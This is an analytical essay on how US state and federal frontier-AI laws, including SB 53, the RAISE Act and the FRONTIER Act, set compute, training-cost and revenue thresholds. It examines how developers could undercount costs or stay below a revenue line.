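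The guidance also counts separately trained models as one model only if the developer later trains them together. Without this condition, a chat model and the separate filter that checks its answers for safety would count as one, and adding a filter could push a developer over the threshold. That concern is reasonable, but the rule is broader than it needs to be. A company could train one model for chemistry and another for programming, send each question to the right one, and count the two separately even though customers use them as a single product. Exempting only safety components would close most of this gap but would lead to disputes over which components qualify.

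The guidance does not mention teacher models or synthetic data (text that one model writes to train another). Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with Google DeepMind staff, argues that such omissions are becoming more serious. Producing the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4, which relied on it unusually heavily, took about 25% as much compute as the model's initial training. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. At that ratio, a company whose teacher model cost $200 million to train could train a student for $6 million. A law that counted only the student's own training would exempt that model.

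Adding the teacher model's full cost to every student model's total would overstate the cost of some students. A tiny model that runs on a phone would count as a $200 million model because a model that expensive wrote some of its training text, even if it had picked up few of the larger model's abilities. A compromise is to always count the cost of generating the data, but to count the teacher's own training only when the student learns mainly by imitating it, though "mainly" would still have to be defined.

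### Ways of lowering the count

The simplest way to undercount training cost is to split the work between companies. Suppose one company trains a model for $60 million and sells it to another, which spends $60 million training it further. If each counts only its own spending, both fall below a $100 million threshold. Under a rule that counts all the training behind a model, whoever paid for it, the finished model cost $120 million. But the buyer may not know what the seller spent, and can't work it out from the sale price. The law would have to make sellers tell buyers what they spent, which is difficult if the seller is abroad.

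A start-up that adapts a freely downloadable model should not have to count the millions someone else spent on it, or the law would cover the small developers it is meant to exempt. But if free models count as costing nothing, a developer could spend $90 million on a model, publish it half-trained, and spend another $90 million finishing it, without ever counting more than $90 million. The law could stop this by requiring any company that made or funded the base model, or shares an owner with one that did, to count the base model's cost. An unrelated company could still finish the published model and count only its own $90 million, although the result would be just as capable. No accounting rule can prevent this without also making the start-up count the cost of the model it adapted.

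A developer can also buy data instead of computing power. If the seller produced the data with a model, the rule can require the buyer to count the computing used to produce it. If the rule counts dollars, the buyer could use the invoice price, or a market price if the two companies are related. The EU's compute count already includes synthetic data, according to Epoch AI, whereas the count in the revoked US executive order did not. Human work is harder to include. A company that pays chemists $50 million to write problems and solutions uses hardly any computing for that work, so a floor based on computing cost leaves out the expense. A floor that included data would include it, but would also count routine licence fees for news archives and books, which have little to do with how dangerous a model is.

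### Who could check the figure

SB 1047 relied on the developer's reasonable assessment of its own cost, which outsiders would often have struggled to dispute. For models trained on ordinary AI chips, Cottier and colleagues give their amortised estimates a 90% range of 0.3 to 4 times the central figure. An outside estimate of $100 million is therefore compatible with a real cost of $30 million to $400 million. The close check on V3's chip-hours was possible only because DeepSeek had published the model's size and the amount of training data, and it could not have detected whether the cost of a teacher model or a failed run had been left out.

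Even for DeepSeek's well-documented models, estimates conflict. Epoch AI estimated that the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero used a fifth as much compute as its base model's initial training. DeepSeek's own tables imply that it took about 4% as many chip-hours. Chips usually run less efficiently during reinforcement learning, so the percentage should be even lower when measured in operations. Either Epoch AI's estimate was much too high or DeepSeek's reported hours are incomplete, and the published papers don't show which.

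Cloud providers have better information, and *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that they estimate how much computing each large customer uses, a practice it calls compute accounting. Total use is an upper limit on the size of any single job, so if all of a customer's chip-hours would cost less than $100 million at market rates, none of its training runs on that cloud can have cost more. A larger total doesn't show that any single run passed $100 million, since it may come from experiments, training several models or answering users' questions. A developer can also divide its work among providers so that each sees only a part, and a developer that owns its chips has no provider to report on it.

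That leaves the developer's internal records. Most large clusters log which jobs ran, on how many chips and for how long. An auditor with access to these logs could fairly easily add up the chip-hours and apply a market price. Deciding which jobs belong to which model would be harder, and the auditor would need written rules on how to treat experiments, teacher models and generated data. SB 1047 contained no such rules. It also required only developers of covered models to hire an outside auditor, so a developer that estimated its own cost at $95 million would not have had to hire one.

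## Revenue tests in SB 53 and the laws that followed it

SB 53 became law in California on 29 September 2025. It keeps SB 1047's compute threshold but replaces the training-cost floor with a test of the developer's yearly revenue. This avoids the accounting problems of a cost floor, because nobody has to decide whether the cost of an experiment or teacher model counts toward a given model. The revenue test determines how many duties a developer has, whereas SB 1047's cost floor determined whether it had any.

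### The two tiers

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the statute, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data, and the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, companies it controls, and companies under the same control.

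| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | None required | Write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", and review it every year |
| Report on each new model | Release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions, contact details | Also summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played |
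| Models in internal use | No regular reports | Summaries of risk assessments to the state, by default every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No additional duty |
| Public statements | No materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Also none about compliance with the framework |
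| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against safety staff, and a notice of their rights | Also an anonymous internal channel for concerns |
| Fines | None in the statute | Up to $1 million per violation |

The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. Large developers, rather than the state, set the capability levels that they treat as dangerous. Each developer explains in its framework what those levels are, what it does when a model reaches them, and how it protects the model from theft.

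The two tiers differ more than the number of shared rows suggests. A smaller frontier developer must publish which languages its model supports, but not whether it has assessed the model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. It must also report incidents, but the clause on fines names only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that does not report an incident faces no fine under SB 53 itself. Its employees can still sue over retaliation, and the attorney general might bring a case under a more general statute, such as California's law against unlawful business practices.

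### From $100 million to $500 million

The 8 July 2025 version of SB 53 defined a "large developer" by compute alone. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for its 16 July hearing, *SB 53* (2025), describes an amendment that added annual revenue above $100 million as a second condition, to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. Anthropic, one of the companies the bill would regulate, had included the same figure in a transparency proposal days earlier.

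The committee presented the amendment as a response to the doubts about compute in the California report on frontier AI, but the amendment fits the report poorly. The passage the committee quoted recommends compute as an easy first filter to find developers who may deserve closer scrutiny. A revenue condition removes some of those developers without examining their models.

In July the bill still had only one tier, so a developer with revenue of $100 million or less would have had no duties. Amendments of 5 September raised the threshold to $500 million and put lighter duties on every other frontier developer, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for 11 September, *SB 53* (2025). A company with $300 million in revenue would therefore avoid the heavier duties, while one with $30 million would have some duties for the first time.

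The committee listed the higher figure, $500 million, among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". Other changes removed independent audits, which were to start in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The analysis doesn't identify who asked for the $500 million figure or why. It still listed two industry groups as opponents and three more as opposed unless the bill changed further, though the committee noted that some might not have had time to update their positions. Anthropic supported the bill. Judging by this record, the first figure came from a company's policy proposal and the second from bargaining. Neither analysis estimates what compliance would cost a developer of a given size.

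When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected in part that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered. SB 53 does little to address this objection, because it uses the same compute threshold and reserves its main duties for companies with high revenue. In the statute's findings, the legislature accepts that models from smaller companies may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may be needed then.

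### The yearly review

The July version would have let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027. But if the attorney general concluded that less well-resourced developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, the remedy was a report to the legislature rather than a new definition. The September amendments removed the power to redefine the term. The California Department of Technology now reviews the definitions every year, with its first report due by 1 January 2027, but can only recommend changes. The $500 million figure stays until the legislature votes to change it and, unlike SB 1047's floor, does not rise with inflation.

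The statute gives the department a separate aim for each definition. "Frontier model" should cover models at the frontier of AI development, and "large frontier developer" should cover "well-resourced frontier developers". The department therefore has to judge the revenue threshold by how well it identifies developers with substantial resources. If a poorly funded laboratory were shown to have built a dangerous model, that would be a reason to revisit the other definitions, but hardly a reason to lower the revenue threshold.

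The department must also consider how early a developer can tell whether it is covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the answer. Revenue is a simple test. Outsiders can check it easily for a listed company such as Alphabet, Google's parent, but a private start-up in the United States usually publishes no accounts. The department must also align with any definition in federal law, as far as the statute's purposes allow.

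The California Department of Technology invited comments on all three definitions until 1 June 2026. Its page for the review contained no recommendation in mid-May.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally used a compute spending test. The version that both houses passed in June 2025 defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train such models. The bill also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's own compute cost exceeded $5 million, which would have dealt with part of the teacher-model problem. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul later replaced the spending test with California's revenue test.

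The switch to a revenue test matters most for laboratories funded by investors rather than sales. A laboratory that had spent $150 million on its first frontier model and sold nothing would have been a large developer under the original New York bill, but is an ordinary frontier developer under the amended one. The amended bill also places in its upper tier a high-revenue company whose only training run above 10^26 operations cost $90 million, which the original would not have covered at all.

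Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington policy organisation, found that all three state laws use revenue only to define a large frontier developer, so none of them completely exempts a frontier developer for having low sales. It also shows that more now depends on the revenue threshold in New York and Illinois than in California. Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire independent auditors. New York and Illinois both require them to file up-to-date information about their ownership and business with state agencies, and allow fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

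California settled on a revenue threshold of $500 million in the same amendments that removed audits from its bill. Illinois then used largely the same definition in a law that requires audits. A company with $400 million in revenue therefore avoids a much bigger obligation in Illinois than in California, though nobody appears to have recalculated the threshold for Illinois's stricter requirements.

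### The federal draft and the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal law for comment (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Its upper tier uses the familiar threshold of $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. The lower tier differs from those in earlier laws because the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) defines even an ordinary frontier developer as having had more than $50 million in revenue.

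Under that condition, a laboratory with $20 million in sales that trains a frontier model in California would have had no federal duty to publish a report on the model or to tell the government about critical safety incidents. California law requires both. The draft would also have suspended, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, noted that this could displace all three state frontier laws. The laboratory would then have had no duties of this kind at either level, although general laws on negligence or fraud would still have applied.

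The lower tier, for developers above $50 million, was somewhat stricter than California's. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, every frontier developer's report on a new model had to include risk assessments and steps to reduce the risk, which SB 53 requires only of large developers. Developers above $500 million also needed a federally licensed auditor to review them every six months.

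The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills. The part on frontier models became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced on 23 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) drops the $50 million condition for ordinary frontier developers, so it again covers laboratories without revenue. Its definitions also create three tiers and combine revenue with spending on AI development.

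| Text | Who has any duties | Who has heavier duties | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53; RAISE Act as amended and SB 315 largely follow it | Every frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million | Preceding calendar year |
| Federal draft, June 2026 | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million | Revenue above $500 million | Preceding calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Every frontier developer | "Large": revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending. "Very large": above $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Preceding 36 months, checked on the first day of each month |

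All of these texts also use the 10^26 compute threshold. The FRONTIER Act's tiers are cumulative. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists public reports on new models and incident reporting for all frontier developers, plus a published framework and a yearly independent audit for large ones, plus continuing assessment by a licensed organisation for very large ones.

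A laboratory with a moderately successful product would earn more than $50 million over three years, or about $17 million a year, so the spending condition would usually decide whether a developer was large. A company with revenue of $20 million a year that spent $1.5 billion on AI over three years would be large under the federal bill but not in California. A company with revenue of $600 million a year that spent $800 million on AI over the same period would be large only in California. The revenue condition would still keep a laboratory with nothing to sell in the lowest tier, whatever it spent.

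A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would review the figures at least every two years, aiming to cover only developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. That is closer to a test of danger than California's "well-resourced" criterion. But the under secretary could only raise the figures. If evidence showed that developers with little revenue were dangerous, Congress would have to lower the figures, just as California's legislature would have had to lower SB 1047's cost floor.

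Both federal texts also define affiliates more narrowly than SB 53, which counts companies that control one another "directly or indirectly". The federal definitions mention only control through an intermediary, so a literal reading would leave out the revenue of a parent that owns a developer directly. This is probably a drafting error, but it could change whether a developer with a high-revenue parent meets the revenue test.

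The bill, H.R. 9925, is with the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Saxena reported on 17 September that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could be ready for a floor vote in December (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Saxena also wrote that the act would set obligations according to what a system can do, but the act's coverage definitions contain no such test. Obernolte's own announcement more accurately describes tiers based on the size of the developer (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

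### Which developers the revenue line affects

A developer's status under SB 53 in 2026 depends on its revenue in 2025. Few companies publish their training compute, and several in the table below publish no financial accounts, so much of it is estimated.

| Developer | Model above 10^26 FLOP? | 2025 revenue, with affiliates | Status under SB 53 in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Almost certainly (estimate) | Billions of dollars (estimate) | Large |
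| Anthropic | Almost certainly (estimate) | Billions of dollars (estimate) | Large |
| Google | Almost certainly (estimate) | About $400 billion (Alphabet) | Large |
| Meta | Probably; Llama 3.1 used 3.8 × 10^25, compute for newer models unknown | About $200 billion | Large if any run has passed 10^26 |
| xAI | Almost certainly (estimate) | Billions of dollars, counting SpaceX (estimate) | Large |
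| Mistral | Unknown | Probably below $500 million (estimate) | Probably ordinary if it has passed 10^26, otherwise not covered |
| DeepSeek | V3 did not, at about 3.3 × 10^24; newer models unknown | Unknown | Not covered on V3's figures |
| Safe Superintelligence | Unknown | Probably none, as it had no product | Ordinary if it has begun a run above 10^26, otherwise not covered |
| Thinking Machines | Unknown | Unknown; almost certainly below $500 million, as its first product appeared late in the year | Ordinary if it has begun a run above 10^26, otherwise not covered |

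Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) named OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies above the same $500 million revenue threshold in the June draft. Meta's revenue is also far above it, so the only doubt is whether Meta has used enough compute to be covered. SB 53's definitions do not exclude foreign companies, but California might find it hard to enforce the law against one with no assets or staff in the state.

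The entry for xAI depends partly on how to read the affiliate rule, because SpaceX took over xAI in early 2026. The revenue test covers what a developer "together with its affiliates" earned in the preceding year, but the statute doesn't specify whether a company that became an affiliate only this year counts. The more natural reading is to add up last year's revenue for the developer and all its current affiliates. The choice of reading makes little difference for xAI, because it had already merged with the social network X in 2025 and X's sales alone probably exceeded $500 million. But if a large company buys a small laboratory in the middle of a year, the reading could determine which duties apply to the laboratory for the rest of that year.

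No company in the table is known to be in the lower tier. The large developers' revenues are so far above $500 million that a threshold of $100 million or $1 billion would also have covered them, and the other four companies may fall below the compute threshold, in which case their revenue would not matter. The long argument over the revenue figure may therefore have changed the duties of very few companies so far, or none. The companies most likely to be in the lower tier are Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, young American companies with enough investment to pay for a frontier training run.

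Without the compute threshold, the revenue test would cover thousands of US companies with revenue above $500 million, including supermarket chains and insurers. Almost none of them trains frontier models, but more could if computing gets cheaper. A run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $192 million at October 2026 prices for H100 chips. If that cost halved every two years, it would be about $24 million after six years, which any of those companies could afford. Each would become a large frontier developer on the day it began such a run, while a start-up with revenue below $500 million would not, even if it trained an identical model.

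### What company-wide revenue tracks

The revenue test measures almost nothing about a conglomerate's AI business. Google earns most of its money from advertising and would be a large frontier developer even if it gave all its models away. The test measures the group's ability to hire safety staff and lawyers. This makes sense if the aim is to find "well-resourced" companies, and it explains why the statute counts affiliates' revenue.

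For a company that only makes AI, revenue has some connection with danger, because better models usually sell better and a model with millions of paying customers gives more people the chance to misuse it. But the connection fails for two kinds of developer that are especially important for safety laws to cover.

A revenue test can miss two kinds of developer. The first releases its models for free download. It may earn little from them, although anyone can copy them and remove their safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw them afterwards. The second keeps its best model to itself. Safe Superintelligence, for example, has set out to build a safe superintelligent system without first selling lesser products. If it succeeded, the most capable model might for a time belong to a company without revenue. SB 53 treats internal use of models as a source of catastrophic risk, but requires only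 large frontier developers to submit regular summaries of that risk. A laboratory that had no sales because it used its model only internally would not have to submit them.

Revenue is also an imperfect guide to resources. A company with $2 billion in the bank and no sales is below the $500 million line, even though a company with $600 million in sales and $2 billion in losses is above it. At October's prices, a single training run at the compute threshold would cost nearly $200 million, or 38% of revenue for a company at the line, so a frontier developer below it probably relies heavily on investors or other outside funders. The "smaller startups" that California's July amendment was meant to protect are companies that can find that much money for one run. They may still merit fewer duties, but not simply because they lack money.

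### The lag from using last year's revenue

SB 53 uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so growth during the current year has no effect until the following January. This delay matters little for most businesses. A company whose revenue rises from $450 million to $540 million counts as large a few months after it passes $500 million, when its revenue is still close to that threshold. The delay matters more for some AI companies because their revenue grows much faster.

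A hypothetical frontier developer has no affiliates, and its revenue grows smoothly at tenfold a year, from $150 million in 2026 to $1.5 billion in 2027.

| Date | What has happened | Status under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 2026 revenue was $150 million | Ordinary |
| Mid-February 2027 | Sales reach a rate of $500 million a year | Ordinary |
| July 2027 | Revenue over the past 12 months passes $500 million | Ordinary |
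| 31 December 2027 | 2027 revenue is $1.5 billion, and sales are running at about $3.8 billion a year | Ordinary |
| 1 January 2028 | The law now looks at 2027 revenue | Large |

The company does not count as large under SB 53 until more than ten months after its sales reached a yearly rate of $500 million. Throughout 2027, it does not need a safety framework or have to send the state summaries about internal use, and it faces no fines under the law. It could release several models in that time.

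The worst case is a company that just misses the $500 million threshold. If it earned $499 million in 2026 and grew tenfold, it would take in almost $5 billion in 2027 while still classed as an ordinary frontier developer. A company that earned $501 million in 2026 would be classed as a large frontier developer from 1 January 2027. With the same growth, the two companies would be in different tiers for all of 2027, even though both would earn about $5 billion that year.

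An advantage of using the previous year's revenue is that once a company has closed its books for that year, it knows its status for the whole of the new one, provided its affiliates stay the same. This is the kind of test the statute favors, one that lets developers know early whether they are covered. A test of current revenue could move a developer into the upper tier in the middle of a training run.

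The FRONTIER Act would check a rolling total every month, which shortens the delay considerably. If the company in the table kept growing at the same rate, its revenue over the preceding 36 months would pass $5 billion in late June 2028. If it had also spent at least $10 billion on AI over the same period, it would become very large on 1 July. Under a calendar-year test with the same $5 billion threshold, it would not qualify until January 2029. The bill also gives a new large developer 90 days to publish its framework. SB 53 sets no grace period, so a fast-growing company in California gets its extra time before it becomes large and has to be ready on 1 January.

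## How a developer could stay below a revenue line

SB 53 guards against avoidance mainly by requiring a developer to add its affiliates' revenue to its own. This prevents a company from staying below the revenue line by moving its frontier training into a subsidiary with no sales. The rule does little about investors who don't control the developer, or about a developer whose own revenue is low because of how it sells its models.

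### What counts as an affiliate

Companies under common control are affiliates, and the controller can be an individual. Two companies controlled by the same founder are affiliates even if neither owns a share of the other. Adding a chain of holding companies doesn't change this, because the statute counts control "through one or more intermediaries".

AGORA's copy of the statute defines neither "control" nor "gross revenues". The affiliate wording closely follows US securities rules, which define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through voting shares, a contract or some other means. A California court would probably use that definition, especially since SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes. Under that definition, a company can control a laboratory without owning most of it, but owning a large share doesn't by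 itself give it control.

### Training in an independent company

Suppose a retailer with $50 billion in sales wants its own frontier model. It buys 30% of a new laboratory for $300 million. Independent founders hold the other shares and appoint the board. The laboratory trains the model and lets the retailer use it for free. The retailer has trained nothing, so it isn't a frontier developer. Money from selling shares isn't revenue, so the laboratory has no revenue and is only an ordinary frontier developer. An accountant might treat part of the $300 million as payment for the model, but the laboratory's revenue would still be below $500 million.

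This works only if the laboratory is independent. If the contract lets the retailer decide what the laboratory trains and when it releases models, the retailer may control the laboratory, in which case the retailer's sales count toward the revenue line. Without that power, the founders can take the laboratory in a direction the retailer dislikes, which few companies would accept just to avoid writing a safety framework.

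Ordinary licensing has a similar effect and is much easier. *More on SB 53*, an essay published before the bill passed, cites a count of about 9,100 US companies with sales above $500 million in 2024. It argues that any of them can avoid the upper tier by licensing and customising another developer's model, and predicts that this will become the usual practice because training a frontier model is so expensive. This matters little when the model comes from a large developer, which already has the full duties, but when it comes from a small one, neither company has them.

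The essay is probably right that customising another company's model is exempt under SB 53. The law defines a frontier developer by the computing that "the person has used, or intends to use", which suggests that another company's training doesn't count. A reader of the essay questioned the exemption because SB 53 counts the computing for the original training run as well as later fine-tuning, so a company that fine-tunes a frontier model might seem to have trained one. The statute could be clearer on this point.

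### Minority investors

The affiliate rule may not cover even the largest AI partnerships. When OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*. Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032 and a $250 billion order for cloud services. But OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors, so Microsoft's revenue doesn't count as OpenAI's unless Microsoft can direct management in some other way.

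Anthropic's case is clearer because its share structure is public. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reported that Amazon would own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7% after its November 2026 share offering, all in non-voting stock. Converting all of Amazon's notes would raise its stake to 23.8%, but Amazon declined to waive a contractual cap on its ownership. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), a company owned by the co-founders has 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and a separate trust generally elects a majority of the board. Anthropic has also committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and $114.5 billion with Google, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Commitments of that size can let the two suppliers put pressure on Anthropic, but they don't give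 them the power to run it.

None of this affects either developer's status in 2026, since both earned far more than $500 million in 2025, but it could have mattered a year earlier. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) put Anthropic's 2025 revenue at nearly $4.6 billion, twelve times the previous year's, which implies about $380 million for 2024. Had SB 53 applied in 2025, Anthropic would have been below the revenue line for the whole year. By then Amazon alone had invested $8 billion in it, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). There is no reason to think Anthropic sought those investments to stay under a threshold that didn't yet exist, so a developer can have billions of dollars in backing and still fall below $500 million in revenue without trying to.

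A developer's spending is a better measure of its backing than its investors' revenue, because spending reflects the money investors put in, whoever owns the shares. If a legislature instead counted the revenue of any investor with, say, 10% of a developer, a start-up that sold a tenth of its shares to Google would immediately count as large, even though it would have no right to call on Google's lawyers or safety staff.

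### Doctrines against artificial splitting

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, consider a similar way around their proposed spending test, in which a developer could divide its research budget among several companies so that none reached the limit. They argue that courts and regulators already have ways to deal with such schemes, and that attempts would be unusually obvious in AI because so few companies work at the frontier.

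In veil piercing, a court disregards the legal separation between a company and its owners. California courts generally do this only if the company and its owner are so closely bound together that they have no real separate existence, and treating them as separate would lead to an unfair result. Judges look for mixed bank accounts, shared staff and offices, and a company with too little money for its business. They use the doctrine sparingly, mostly to make an owner pay a company's debts, so it is poorly suited to adding up the revenue of related companies.

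The integrated-enterprise test from US labour law fits better because courts and agencies use it for size thresholds. The main federal law on workplace discrimination covers employers with at least 15 employees, and those with at least 50 must offer family and medical leave. To decide whether to count two companies' staff together, a court asks how far their operations overlap, whether they share management, who controls labour relations, and who owns or finances them. Under this test, a laboratory that worked from its backer's offices under the same executives could be combined with its backer even if the two had different shareholders.

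Courts disagree about how readily to treat affiliated companies as one. In *Papa v. Katy Industries* (1999), a federal appeals court rejected the four-factor approach for small-employer exemptions, but said a business could still lose its exemption if it had split itself into small companies expressly to avoid the discrimination laws. Applied to AI, that rule would cover a developer whose emails discussed dividing the company to stay under $500 million, but not one with an ordinary business reason for the same structure.

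Banking law goes furthest towards counting minority investors. Under the Bank Holding Company Act, a company controls a bank if it holds 25% of any class of voting shares, if it can elect most of the directors, or if the Federal Reserve finds that it has a controlling influence. The Fed also presumes control when an investor holds a third of the total equity, or when it holds a smaller voting stake but has board seats or substantial business with the bank. Microsoft's 27% stake might count under the first rule, if it included at least 25% of a class of voting shares. Amazon and Google would probably not count, because their shares carry no votes and each holds well under a third of Anthropic.

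SB 53 could borrow from any of these fields, but its affiliate rule already covers the scheme Ball and Ramakrishnan had in mind, where one owner divides a business among companies it still controls. Their argument is weaker against a genuine minority investment made in plain view. A court might also hesitate to go beyond the affiliates the legislature chose to count. Only the attorney general can sue for the statute's fines, which are at most $1 million per violation. A developer with a doubtful claim to be below the revenue line may find it cheaper to defend that claim than to restructure.

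### Gross and net revenue

Two developers can sell the same amount through a cloud company and report very different revenue. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, Anthropic recorded the full price of such sales and treated the cloud company's share as a marketing cost, while OpenAI recorded only its 20% cut of sales on Microsoft's Azure. Both methods complied with US accounting rules. *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI's revenue, but hasn't yet eclipsed it* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that recording the full price would have added as much as $8 billion to OpenAI's annualized revenue.

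A developer isn't entirely free to choose between reporting gross and net revenue. Under US accounting rules, a seller that controls the service before the customer receives it is the "principal" and records the full price. A company that only arranges the sale is an "agent" and records its fee. Setting the price and being responsible for delivery are signs of a principal. Anthropic told Reuters that it was the principal in its sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI has told investors that gross reporting inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. To report net revenue, a developer may have to change its contracts so that the cloud company becomes the principal.

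A hypothetical developer's customers spend $700 million a year on its models, $280 million directly and $420 million through a cloud company.

| Who sells to the cloud customers | Developer's share of cloud sales | Developer's revenue | Above $500 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Records the full price | $700 million | Yes |
| The cloud company | 84% | $633 million | Yes |
| The cloud company | 20% | $364 million | No |

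The 84% comes from Anthropic's 2025 figures, which suggest that the cloud companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar. With 60% of sales going through the cloud, this developer falls below the line only if its share is less than about 52%. A developer with a share that low usually receives less money, rather than just accounting for it differently, often in return for the cloud company paying to run the model. HotHardware reported that Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue in April 2026. If so, Azure customers' spending on OpenAI's models no longer adds to OpenAI's revenue.

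The affiliate rule doesn't close this gap unless the cloud company controls the developer. "Gross" most naturally means revenue before expenses, so a developer that is the seller can't subtract its partner's fees. But if the cloud company is the seller, the customer's payment is the cloud company's revenue, however widely people use the model. A legislature could close the gap by counting everything customers pay for access to a developer's models, regardless of which company bills them.

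The method does not change Anthropic's current status. Recording only 20% of its cloud sales would have cut its 2025 revenue from nearly $4.6 billion to about $2.9 billion.

### Delaying sales or doing without them

A developer approaching $500 million in November could postpone a product launch until January or sell annual subscriptions late in the year. Accountants normally spread subscription revenue over the months of service, so $120 million of one-year contracts starting on 1 October adds only $30 million to that year's total. The other $90 million counts toward the next year, when it makes the threshold harder to avoid. If a court read "gross revenues" as money received, and customers paid in advance, the full $120 million would count in the first year.

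A company that keeps its model for internal use can stay below the revenue line only while it has little other income. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses a powerful model to make money on the financial markets. It is also unclear under the statute whether trading profits are "gross revenues", but a drug company that used its own model to discover medicines would have to count its drug sales. Critics consider it a flaw that the test counts revenue from any source, but here it means the test can cover companies that use their models only internally.

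If a small laboratory gives away its model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model works), an independent hosting company can earn billions from running the model, and none of that counts toward the laboratory's revenue. The laboratory must still publish SB 53's basic report, because the statute treats making a model available for copying or modification as deployment. Developers have other reasons to give models away, such as attracting users and researchers, so a low tier under SB 53 is more likely to be a side effect than a motive.

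### Whether holding revenue down would pay

Suppose that the extra duties cost a developer F a year and that it keeps a fraction m of each additional dollar of sales as profit. Let R be the revenue it would have if it made no effort to avoid the line. Holding sales at $500 million loses a profit of m × (R − $500 million), so it pays only if:

**R − $500 million < F ÷ m**

If the line is $500 million in revenue, crossing it costs a developer $10 million, and its profit margin is 20%, then a developer heading for $540 million in revenue would give up $8 million in profit by staying at the line and save $10 million. One heading for $600 million would give up $20 million for the same saving. Only developers that would otherwise have revenue between $500 million and $550 million have a reason to hold back, and a fast-growing company doesn't stay in that range for long.

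| Growth in revenue per year | Time to grow from $500 million to $550 million | Chance that a calendar year's total falls in that range |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 year | Almost certain |
| Doubling | 50 days | About 1 in 7 |
| Tenfold | 15 days | About 1 in 24 |

The last column matters because SB 53's revenue test uses only calendar-year totals. A company that doubles its revenue every year has just one annual total between $500 million and $1 billion. If that total is equally likely to fall anywhere along the company's growth path, it has about a 14% chance of being below $550 million. Even then, the company could delay crossing the line by only one year, because to stay below $500 million the next year it would have to give up roughly half its sales.

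Both inputs are uncertain. Nobody has published a good estimate of F for SB 53. The legislature found that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, so for a company that would publish one anyway, F may be well below $10 million. Mandatory audits in Illinois would raise it, and a developer might also value keeping its risk assessments private. At a 20% margin, F would have to reach $100 million before a company heading for $1 billion in revenue would gain from stopping at $500 million.

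Anthropic's operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 was $974 million on sales of $11.6 billion, about 8%, according to Hindustan Times. Using that as m would widen the range to about $119 million. But this margin is an average that includes the cost of training new models. Serving one more customer costs much less as a share of the added revenue, so the right m is probably higher and the range narrower.

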